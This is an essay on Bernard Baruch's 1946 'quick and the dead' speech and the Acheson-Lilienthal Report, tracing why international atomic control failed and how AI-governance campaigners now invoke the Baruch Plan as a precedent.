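# Bernard Baruch's 1946 "quick and the dead" speech as a precedent for AI governance

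## What did Baruch propose in June 1946, and where did the plan come from?

In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed to place the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its atomic bombs once that authority was working. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had served American presidents since the First World War, presented the plan in New York on 14 June 1946, at the opening session of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Most of it came from a State Department study of March 1946, to which Baruch added a demand that no great power be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union proposed a different scheme five days later, and the talks ended in 1949 without agreement. Campaigners for international control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now quote Baruch's speech, especially its opening line about "the quick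 and the dead".

### From Hiroshima to the UN commission

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later, and no other country had the weapon until 1949. People close to the bomb project had long expected the monopoly to be short. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about a post-war arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior scientific advisers to the US government, estimated the American and British lead at three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they held that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security after that.

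"International control" then meant placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. It became official policy on 15 November 1945, when President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, which had both helped to build the bomb, issued a joint declaration. They reasoned that the bomb was a means of destruction without precedent, that no adequate military defence against it existed, and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of it. Because much of the knowledge needed to run an atomic industry could also be used to make bombs, they offered to share basic science with all nations but would withhold the practical details until safeguards existed. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission. The Soviet Union joined the initiative at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly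 passed the ministers' draft resolution without a dissenting vote.

The resolution gave the UN Atomic Energy Commission four tasks, which Baruch, in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), read out in his speech. The commission was to make proposals for:

- exchanging basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends
- controlling atomic energy to the extent necessary to keep its use peaceful
- eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
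- protecting states that comply against violations and evasions by others, through inspection and other means.

The commission was to work in stages, with success at each stage building the confidence needed for the next. On security matters it answered to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Soviet negotiators had asked for that provision in Moscow, according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a history of the negotiations written for the US Congress. The commission's work on security was therefore already subject to the veto five months before Baruch attacked that power.

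### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Because the American delegate would need a proposal, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants to do the detailed work. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They toured the secret plants, spent more than seven weeks on the problem and delivered their study on 16 March. It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, though Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names Oppenheimer as its primary author.

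*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the remedy most people then had in mind, under which nations would promise not to make bombs but would keep their own mines and reactors and admit international inspectors. The consultants concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

The consultants began with the overlap between peaceful and military work. If a government may lawfully mine uranium and run reactors, an inspector who finds a mine or a reactor has found no violation, and must then establish what the government intends to do with the product. That would require control at every step from ore to weapon, by people who knew the processes as well as the operators did. The consultants doubted that such people would take the job, since good scientists would find policing and auditing dreary. By one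 estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals as well as instruments, regardless of rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. Every such check would call the host country's good faith into question, and the consultants thought Americans would resent it as much as anyone.

They also saw a political problem behind these practical ones. Nations that develop the same dangerous technology side by side will suspect each other, and that suspicion gives them a reason to start secret programmes. The Spectator (1946), a London weekly, accepted the technical part of this argument a week after Baruch's speech, writing that inspectors "would not always know what to look for".

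The consultants proposed transferring all dangerous atomic work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a weapon: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a bomb. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do all the mining and refining. It would also own and run the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms could still use radioactive tracers for medicine and run small research reactors and certain power reactors, all under licence.

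Verification, or checking that others are keeping an agreement, would then become much easier. Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only need to find it. Much of the inspection would happen through geological surveys and visits by the Authority's engineers to licensed plants. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its case to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access.

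The plan relied on two claims about uranium. The consultants wrote that it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich ores occur only under special geological conditions. The first claim was correct, but Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed, and control of the mines was no longer workable.

The consultants also insisted that the Authority do its own research. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but future plants might be smaller and use less. An agency with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise a new route to the bomb.

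A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think that UN guards could prevent this. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they proposed instead that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one nation seized those within its borders, the others would have similar plants within theirs. In 1946 every such plant was in the United States, and other nations had to rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants estimated that a nation would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, which they considered a substantial time for others to prepare.

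"Denaturing" was a further precaution, and the one the public misunderstood most. It meant mixing an atomic explosive with another isotope of the same element, which made the material unsuitable for bombs but left it usable as reactor fuel. Isotopes of an element have the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The Authority could lease denatured fuel to national and private power stations with only light supervision. This would open much of the industry to them, but not all of it, because the fuel had to come from dangerous plants. The consultants estimated that for each kilowatt from a safe reactor, the Authority would generate about one kilowatt in a plant it had to control itself.

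On 9 April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, issued a press release correcting some readers' belief that denaturing would make the bomb impossible (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They explained that a nation could remove the denaturant with smaller plants of the same type as those at Oak Ridge. Building the plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed in secret. In some cases, denatured material would still explode, but with much less force. The scientists expected denaturing to be useful within the larger scheme but warned against relying on it alone.

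The last part of the study covered the transition. Control would begin with raw materials, then extend to production plants and finally to explosives, and the United States would release its secrets in the same order. Neither the consultants nor Acheson's committee set a date for ending American bomb production. The committee's covering letter left that decision to the US government, and the consultants pointed out that if the plan failed partway through, the United States would still have its plants and be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

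### Baruch takes over

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee forwarded the report to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch to lead the American side, according to a US Energy Department history. Truman appointed him the next day. Wu attributes the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress, where many members feared that the administration would give away atomic secrets. Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that he would not agree to any disclosures without safeguards, and its chairman promised to confirm him without a hearing.

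Ten days later the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Baruch resented this because the public might take the report for settled policy, which would make him a "messenger boy" for a plan he'd had no say in. He was satisfied only after talks with Truman and Byrnes convinced him that his own views would count. He and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power he had received. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to continue under Baruch, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public.

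Baruch relied instead on a small group of associates, mostly from banking and business. One of them, the banker John Hancock, wrote a memorandum about a conversation with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April. Hancock doubted that Americans would be willing to launch an atomic attack on a country merely because it had broken the agreement, and called this "the crux of the issue before us". The consultants had left open the question of what should happen to a violator, and Baruch built his speech around it.

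### The speech of 14 June

Baruch began: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." "Quick" here has its old sense of "living". The pairing comes from the English Bible. It appears in the King James Version in passages about divine judgment in Acts, 2 Timothy and 1 Peter, and English-speaking Christians also knew it from the Apostles' Creed. Baruch was describing a choice between life and death, which he restated a few lines later as "World Peace or World Destruction".

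A common story credits Herbert Bayard Swope, a journalist and old friend of Baruch's, with the "quick and the dead" line. This is plausible, since Wu lists Swope as a member of the delegation, and American Heritage (1997) reports that Baruch's autobiography credits Swope with "cold war", another famous phrase from a Baruch speech. But this doesn't show that Swope supplied this line, so the attribution is best treated as unconfirmed.

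Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, close to the consultants' design. It would own or manage all atomic activities potentially dangerous to world security, and control, inspect and license all others. It would also have a duty to foster the beneficial uses of atomic energy, and it would carry out research and development so as to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge". Baruch attached great weight to this research, arguing that an Authority that understood the technology better than any government could recognise misuse, and that its knowledge would give it power beyond its legal rights.

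He then listed five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties:

1. holding or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. illegally keeping, or separating out, material from which a bomb could be made
3. seizure of a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed
4. wilful interference with the Authority's work
5. running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

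Baruch named the offences and left the penalties for the nations to settle, asking only that punishment be as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

Baruch wanted violators punished, but the veto could prevent this. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could block penalties against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said, and he stressed that he meant only atomic energy. He did not propose another voting rule, though Atomic Archive's history of the Manhattan Project says he wanted a simple majority.

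Well into the speech, Baruch turned to speed: "The bomb does not wait upon debate. To delay may be to die." This argument is separate from the opening line, though readers who take "quick" in its modern sense can easily confuse the two. It depends on an estimate of how long another country would need to build a bomb. Baruch accepted that a country starting from nothing might need several years. But he said that once the basic information was widely known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

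The 12-month figure thus assumes that the plan is already in force. It is the warning the system would give if a member violated the plan, not an estimate of how fast the Soviet Union could get the bomb in 1946 or of how soon the nations had to sign. The figure is close to the consultants' own, although they had allowed a year or more for a militarily significant number of weapons, while Baruch was estimating the time to a first bomb. He conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one.

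The consultants and Baruch drew different conclusions from similar numbers. The consultants thought a year was long enough for other countries to arm themselves using the plants on their own territory. Baruch wanted the United Nations to act together and feared that it would decide too late. But a year is not obviously too short for the Security Council to hold a vote. The stronger reason to remove the veto is that an offender could use it to block its own punishment, however much time there was.

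In return, the United States would give up its weapon, but only after "an adequate system for control" was agreed and operating, with punishments in place. Then the manufacture of bombs would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the terms of the treaty, and the Authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch added that all this was subject to American constitutional processes, so Congress would have a role. The United States would immediately share enough information for the commission to understand the proposals, and more once the treaty was ratified and the Authority existed. It would hand over control of its own activities in stages.

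### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the consultants' central idea, and some of the changes that writers credit to him are slight. Summerscales, for example, says Baruch added mandatory inspection and the condition that the United States would disarm only after the plan took effect. But the consultants had already given the Authority inspectors with rights of access. They and Acheson's committee had also allowed the United States to go on making bombs well into the transition, though they left the timing of disarmament open and Baruch stated it as a condition.

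Barnard and colleagues had already proposed much of another supposed novelty in Baruch's plan, an early survey of raw materials. They had called control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake", with continuous surveys as one of its principal tasks. Baruch said that getting complete information on uranium and thorium should be among the Authority's earliest aims, and that fair plans for production had to wait for it. At most, he put more stress on knowing what existed before deciding who should control it.

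Baruch left more room for private industry than the consultants had, though the difference was one of degree. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible to nations and companies, but they insisted that the Authority itself do all the mining and own the production plants. Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which would let someone else own a plant that the Authority ran, and he let the form of control over each type of uranium deposit depend on geology and economics. Beyond that, he wanted as little interference as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships".

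Baruch's substantial additions to the consultants' plan were punishment for violations and the removal of the veto. The consultants had designed a system that would give unmistakable warning, and had left the response to other nations, acting alone or together. Atomic Archive's history states that they deliberately did not address enforcement or the veto. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, judges that Baruch's punishment clause went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch argued that earlier treaties had merely renounced weapons and had failed, and that the public now wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He called punishment the very heart of the security system. When the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June, the loss of the veto was the only part of Baruch's proposal he addressed directly.

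## Why did the plan fail?

Gromyko's counterproposal of 19 June, the Gromyko Plan, put disarmament first. States would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, within three months of its taking effect. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. A second resolution proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and one to study ways of making states comply, including sanctions. The veto would stay. Wu quotes Joseph Nogee, who wrote a history of Soviet policy on atomic control and judged the proposal to be a few principles rather than a plan, because Soviet statements deliberately left the form of control vague.

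### The negotiations and the votes

In July, Gromyko told the Commission's main working committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The committee put off further debate until a scientific panel had reported on whether control was possible. On 2 October the panel reported that it knew of no technical reason why control would be impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because most of the information came from the United States and he considered it incomplete.

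Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked the plan in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 29 October. He called it a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that one side's bombs might meet "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other (David Holloway, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Wilson Center, 2020). The speech stunned American officials, who had taken Molotov's friendly remarks on arriving in New York as a sign of a softer Soviet position.

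By late December the Commission had met 82 times in 28 weeks, by *Time* magazine's count. According to the Australian delegation's cable to Canberra, Poland stalled at the final meeting, and Australia suggested that the two objectors abstain and name the passages they disliked. After lunch the United States pressed for a vote. Ten members approved a report based largely on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

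Accounts differ on where and when the vote took place. The number of votes shows that it was in the Commission, which had twelve members. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the record of a session that February, lists only eleven members. The New York Herald Tribune's story, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and a US government chronology in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents both date the vote to 30 December. The US Energy Department's history gives the 31st, probably because the Commission's chairman sent the report to the Council that day, as the Council's record shows.

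The abstentions blocked nothing in the Commission. The Soviet Union used its veto only in 1948, when the Council voted on the Commission's reports.

| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission, first report | 10 for, none against; Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| September 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission, second report | 10 for, Soviet Union against; Poland abstained |
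| Summer 1948 | Security Council, approval of all the reports | Soviet veto |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly, approval of the majority plan | 40 for, 6 against, 4 abstentions |

Baruch and his staff resigned after the first of these votes. In March 1947 the UN Security Council sent the question back to the Commission. The Council never took up the Commission's second report because it was dealing with Palestine and Kashmir. In May 1948 the Commission reported an impasse and asked to stop work. The Ukrainian delegate to the Council, Dmitry Manuilsky, then accused the United States there of trying to wreck the Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Truman announced the test on 23 September, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

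### Who would have to move first

The most telling American criticism of the plan came from Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce. On 23 July 1946 he wrote to Truman asking how American bomb production, bomb tests and overseas air bases would look to Moscow. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe reproduce, he compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union's two cards were things the Americans did not know: how far its atomic science had advanced and how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to show both cards at the start, after which the Americans would decide whether to go on playing.

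Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have exposed its nuclear program before the United States gave up its bombs. Surveyors would have mapped Soviet ore deposits, and contact with Soviet laboratories would have shown how close the country was to a bomb. The United States would have transferred its plants only in later stages, and disposed of its weapons last. If Congress had balked before then, or a quarrel over Germany or Iran had ended the arrangement, the United States would still have had its bombs, while the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Moscow would have needed a great deal of confidence in American good faith to accept it, and it had very little.

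Wallace somewhat overstated the contrast. The survey would have covered every country, and the Americans were also keeping a uranium secret. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, was quietly trying to corner the world's high-grade ore. Still, a country that already had bombs would lose much less by revealing its mines than a country that had none.

The Gromyko Plan had the same defect with the roles reversed. The United States would have destroyed its weapons within three months and then relied on the Soviet Union to agree to effective control. Soviet delegates conceded that nobody could guarantee this second agreement. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Vannevar Bush had raised this problem with Acheson's committee months earlier. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should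 not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

Wallace's remedy was a treaty with a definite sequence of events. The American side never offered such a treaty. The consultants had added a discussion of stages to their report only because Acheson's committee insisted, and Baruch said little more about stages. The Commission's majority said only that weapons should be eliminated once the safeguards clearly gave every member security, but not how anyone would know when that had happened. In 1947 the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. The Americans wanted to settle who would control the nuclear fuel from dismantled bombs, and the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destroying the weapons.

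A timetable might have narrowed the gap, for instance by requiring the United States to stop making bombs on the day the surveyors entered Soviet territory. But it could not have made the exchange fully safe for both sides, because the Soviet Union could not take back the information it gave up, while the United States would still know how to rebuild its weapons.

*Wallace Again*, a newspaper story in Papers Past, reports that Wallace accepted that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up, but wanted to try anyway. The Commerce Department published his letter on 18 September, and Truman demanded his resignation two days later. In October, Baruch called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the deadlock, according to an editorial note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*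 in Eleanor Roosevelt's papers.

### The veto

Baruch spent much of his effort trying to exempt the punishment of violators from the veto. He was right that a violator with a veto could block its own punishment, and American delegates added that states would be accepting the exemption freely when they signed the treaty.

The columnist Walter Lippmann objected in the Washington Post on 20 June that if a great power broke the treaty badly enough to deserve punishment, cooperation in the United Nations would already have collapsed. The other powers would then have to decide whether to fight, and a veto in the Council could not stop them. Acheson made the same objection. Wallace likewise pointed out that once a signatory broke the treaty, the rest could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

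The Americans' own legal paper strengthens this reply. In July the US delegation pointed out that Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of individual and collective self-defence against armed attack. It suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for one. With such a clause, the United States and its allies could have claimed a legal right to act against a violator even if the veto remained.

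If the veto mattered so little in a crisis, though, the Soviet Union's resistance to giving it up makes more sense as fear of a permanent hostile majority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that the United States would in practice run any controlling body. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later described the majority plan as an international trust that the United States would dominate through its votes. The votes in the Commission gave them grounds for this view. Without the veto, the same majority could have put the authority of the United Nations behind a war against the Soviet Union.

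The United States was also unwilling to give up its veto in general. When the powers drafted the UN Charter, it insisted on a veto partly because it would not let other countries order American forces into action. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee still expected every great power to oppose removing the veto from decisions about armed force.

The Soviet Union objected not only to giving up its veto over punishments but also to international ownership of atomic plants and most of the proposed inspection. The Herald Tribune was therefore too hopeful in December 1946 when it called the veto the only major point of disagreement. The Soviet Union showed a small sign of movement on the veto in 1947, when it proposed an amendment allowing the control body to make some decisions by majority vote. Wu, following the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, treats this as an opportunity that Baruch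 missed, although Baruch had already resigned. The American position on the veto gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse the plan, but dropping it would not have settled the harder disputes over ownership and inspection.

### Inspection and secrecy

For an agreement to work, inspectors had to see enough to satisfy Washington that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, but not so much that the Soviet Union felt unsafe. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, find it hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that could have met both conditions.

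The two sides' proposals on inspection were far apart. The Commission's majority wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to the territory of every member state, along with ground and aerial surveys to find hidden plants. Its second report added warrant procedures for some cases. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants, which American officials regarded as little more than checking the books, but not permanently stationed inspectors. The majority also complained that the Soviet proposals barely covered undeclared plants, which worried the Americans most.

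Soviet fears had a practical basis. A map of mines and reactors could also serve as a list of targets, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Wallace described this view in his letter and called it "not only immoral, but stupid". Foreign inspectors might also have noticed how much damage the war had done, and Stalin's government had its own reasons to fear openness.

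The consultants had favoured international ownership partly because it would need less inspection. But it would have put foreigners in charge of an important industry inside the Soviet Union, which the Soviet government was hardly more willing to accept than inspectors.

The American need for access was just as real. The 1949 Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. An agreement limited to declared plants would have given no warning of a hidden Soviet programme. This conflict would have remained even if both governments had negotiated sincerely, so it explains the failure better than the veto does.

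### What Stalin wanted

Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Some forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have refused to abandon the Soviet bomb, and he believed Stalin knew that Truman would keep the American one. Holloway takes the remark from a book by Anatolii Gromyko, the diplomat's son. The recollection is late, but it comes from the man who conducted the negotiations, and it fits what Stalin did.

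Cables from Stalin's files, which the Wilson Center published with Holloway's essay, show how closely he followed the talks. In October 1946, Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov proposed to Stalin that they add a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, placed within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later.

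Holloway is cautious about treating this as a real concession, though the public record alone might suggest it was one. He argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a coherent alternative. The timing supports him, since Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out control. Two years later, a draft directive for the Soviet delegation still treated limits on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

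The Soviet bomb programme by itself proves only that Stalin was unwilling to depend on the talks, since the United States also went on making bombs while it negotiated. But Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in principle, and historians have found little sign that he feared an arms race. He would therefore probably have refused any agreement the Americans could accept.

### What Washington wanted

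Many American officials saw no great hurry. Their estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ran from 5 to 25 years, and Groves usually said 20. He based this estimate partly on his uranium purchases, claiming in December 1945 that the Western powers' buying agency controlled 97 per cent of world output. Because he kept the purchases secret, other officials could not properly check his reasoning. Officials who accepted his estimate had much less reason to compromise than those who accepted Bush and Conant's limit of four years.

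Officials also wanted to keep the bomb because they saw it as the main defence of Western Europe against a larger Soviet army, and some expected it to help them in other disputes.

It is harder to tell whether the plan was propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and negotiated only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union did much the same while trying to learn about the American programme. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock for the alternative view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. Baruch's behaviour that spring fits that view poorly, because he seems to have wanted an agreement, though only a nearly perfect one. He urged Byrnes to let him propose abolishing all major weapons, arguing that nothing less could guarantee security, but Byrnes refused.

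According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians think Baruch's team saw the plan as the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", which fits that view.

### Could better diplomacy have saved it?

Some writers think the United States missed a chance to reach an agreement. Joseph Lieberman, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on heavily, criticised the government for approaching Moscow in December 1945 only after consulting Britain and Canada, which could look like a conspiracy. He also suggested that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if Washington had accepted Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu considers this impossible to prove or disprove. Oppenheimer put much of the blame on Soviet non-cooperation, but he also faulted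 the United States for working through UN committees instead of dealing directly with the Soviet leadership. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, had proposed a more direct approach in September 1945, starting with a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union before any wider scheme.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing one cause would not have been enough to prevent it. They point to the problems of staging and inspection, Stalin's commitment to his own bomb, weak support for control in Washington, growing mistrust over Europe and Iran, and confused policymaking. They add that even a signed agreement might soon have broken down. Stalin's refusal alone would have been enough to defeat the plan, whereas confused policymaking need not prevent a treaty that both sides want. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that they had much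 less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side.

The disagreement is largely about whether Stalin would have agreed to any terms acceptable to Washington. Nobody tested this, because the United States never made him a direct offer with fixed dates for its own disarmament. The critics are right that the Americans negotiated badly, but have not shown that a better offer would have persuaded Stalin to admit inspectors or stop his programme. On present evidence, Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger case.

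They do allow that control might have come about in very different circumstances:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in late 1945 and more accommodating successors take over.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are evenly matched in both conventional and atomic forces, so that each can give up the same things.
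- Leaders on both sides look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more.
- The United States destroys the Soviet programme in a preventive strike, or forces Moscow to end it.

The last of these would have been control by force, which is far from what Baruch proposed. Later events lend some support to the point about evenly matched forces. Wu reports one explanation for why the strategic arms talks of the following decades started slowly, which is that Soviet leaders would not bargain until they had caught up with the United States. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in May 1972. By then satellites and other remote sensors could monitor some nuclear activities without inspectors entering Soviet territory, and the agreements left both arsenals in place.

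## How are the speech and the plan used in arguments about AI?

Some writers retell the events of 1946 to argue that the world faces a stark choice and has little time to make it. Others cite the plan as evidence that a government can adopt a radical proposal as official policy, and a few use it as a design for an institution. Most of these writers are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They refer to the plan more often than they quote the speech, and some of the most detailed proposals for an AI treaty mention neither.

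### A stark choice and little time

An essay posted on an online forum in June 2026 quotes the first five sentences of the speech, from "the quick and the dead" to the choice between world peace and world destruction, and presents superintelligence as a second crossroads. The essay first tells the story of the Baruch Plan without identifying the plan, the date or the technology. In this account, an American government a few years ahead of its rivals hears from scientists that a new technology threatens humanity's existence, and proposes at the United Nations to place it under international authority. But the writer is unsure which lessons of the plan matter most, so the quotation conveys urgency without supporting any particular policy.

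ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep humans in control of AI, tells a similar story in *Cold War to Code War* (2024), but does not quote Baruch. It takes its warnings instead from the physicist Leo Szilard and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It then lists times when nuclear war came close: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a NATO exercise in 1983 that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an attack, and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for a missile in 1995. It presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to these close calls.

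Baruch told his audience to choose between peace and destruction. The world has so far had neither, so a sceptic could conclude that the choice was false. ControlAI would answer that the close calls show the nuclear balance was fragile and humanity accepted far more risk than it should have. That risk is a good reason to fear an arms race, but it doesn't show that Baruch's plan would have prevented one, since even a signed agreement might soon have broken down.

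ControlAI also concludes from the plan's failure that governments resist giving up sovereignty. It recommends starting with measures that build trust, such as shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems. Its model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. It describes the power that states give up in arms control as "largely symbolic", which is less convincing because the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal mines and laboratories that American bombers could then target.

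The argument about time can also be made without Baruch. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues that governments could monitor a ban today because one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible. This is a stronger case for haste than a quotation, because readers can check each step. Baruch, too, supported his warning about delay with an estimate of how quickly a country could build a bomb.

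### Evidence that radical proposals can become policy

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies in general. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Zaidi and Dafoe's. By Hatz's account, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the bomb's spectacular effect and a sense of international crisis led people to take seriously ideas that would normally have looked naive or extreme. The timing fits this explanation, since international control became official policy only after Hiroshima, more than a year after Bohr's first appeals.

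Zaidi and Dafoe add that technical experts may be critical to such efforts but need political skill. They also say that the public can push governments towards cooperation, though it is often poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Hatz reports their argument that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Groves's secret uranium purchases, for example, hampered deliberation inside the American government.

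The plan can be used this way even if AI has little in common with uranium. The United States offered in 1946 to put its most important technology under international control, so it is wrong to say that no leading power would ever make such an offer. Hatz makes a similar point about the literature as a whole, arguing that the nuclear comparison can widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss even where the technologies differ greatly.

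But the United States only made a formal offer to give up the bomb, and many American officials were in no hurry to do so. The episode shows that a government can propose giving up such an advantage, but not that it would follow through.

According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control. They accept that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may need solutions on that scale. Hatz also cites them for the criticism that the main alternative, a club of technologically advanced states that controls access for everyone else, could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear order has done.

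Some researchers use only a detail. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a collection of case studies of security agreements, has a footnote quoting the consultants' hope that atomic energy would become a creative field in which people "may take pride as participants".

Others use the same history as a warning. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead.

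### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who works on digital security, has tried to turn the plan into a practical model for governing AI. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, in June 2024, he suggested that Ilya Sutskever and other leading researchers write an "Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI", as Oppenheimer had done for atomic energy. Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had just announced a company to build safe superintelligence.

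Guerreschi gives two dates for the start of his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) says it launched on 18 December 2024, but in a fundraising post from early 2026 he says he convened the group in July 2024. Both dates could be right if he gathered the members in July and announced the coalition in December.

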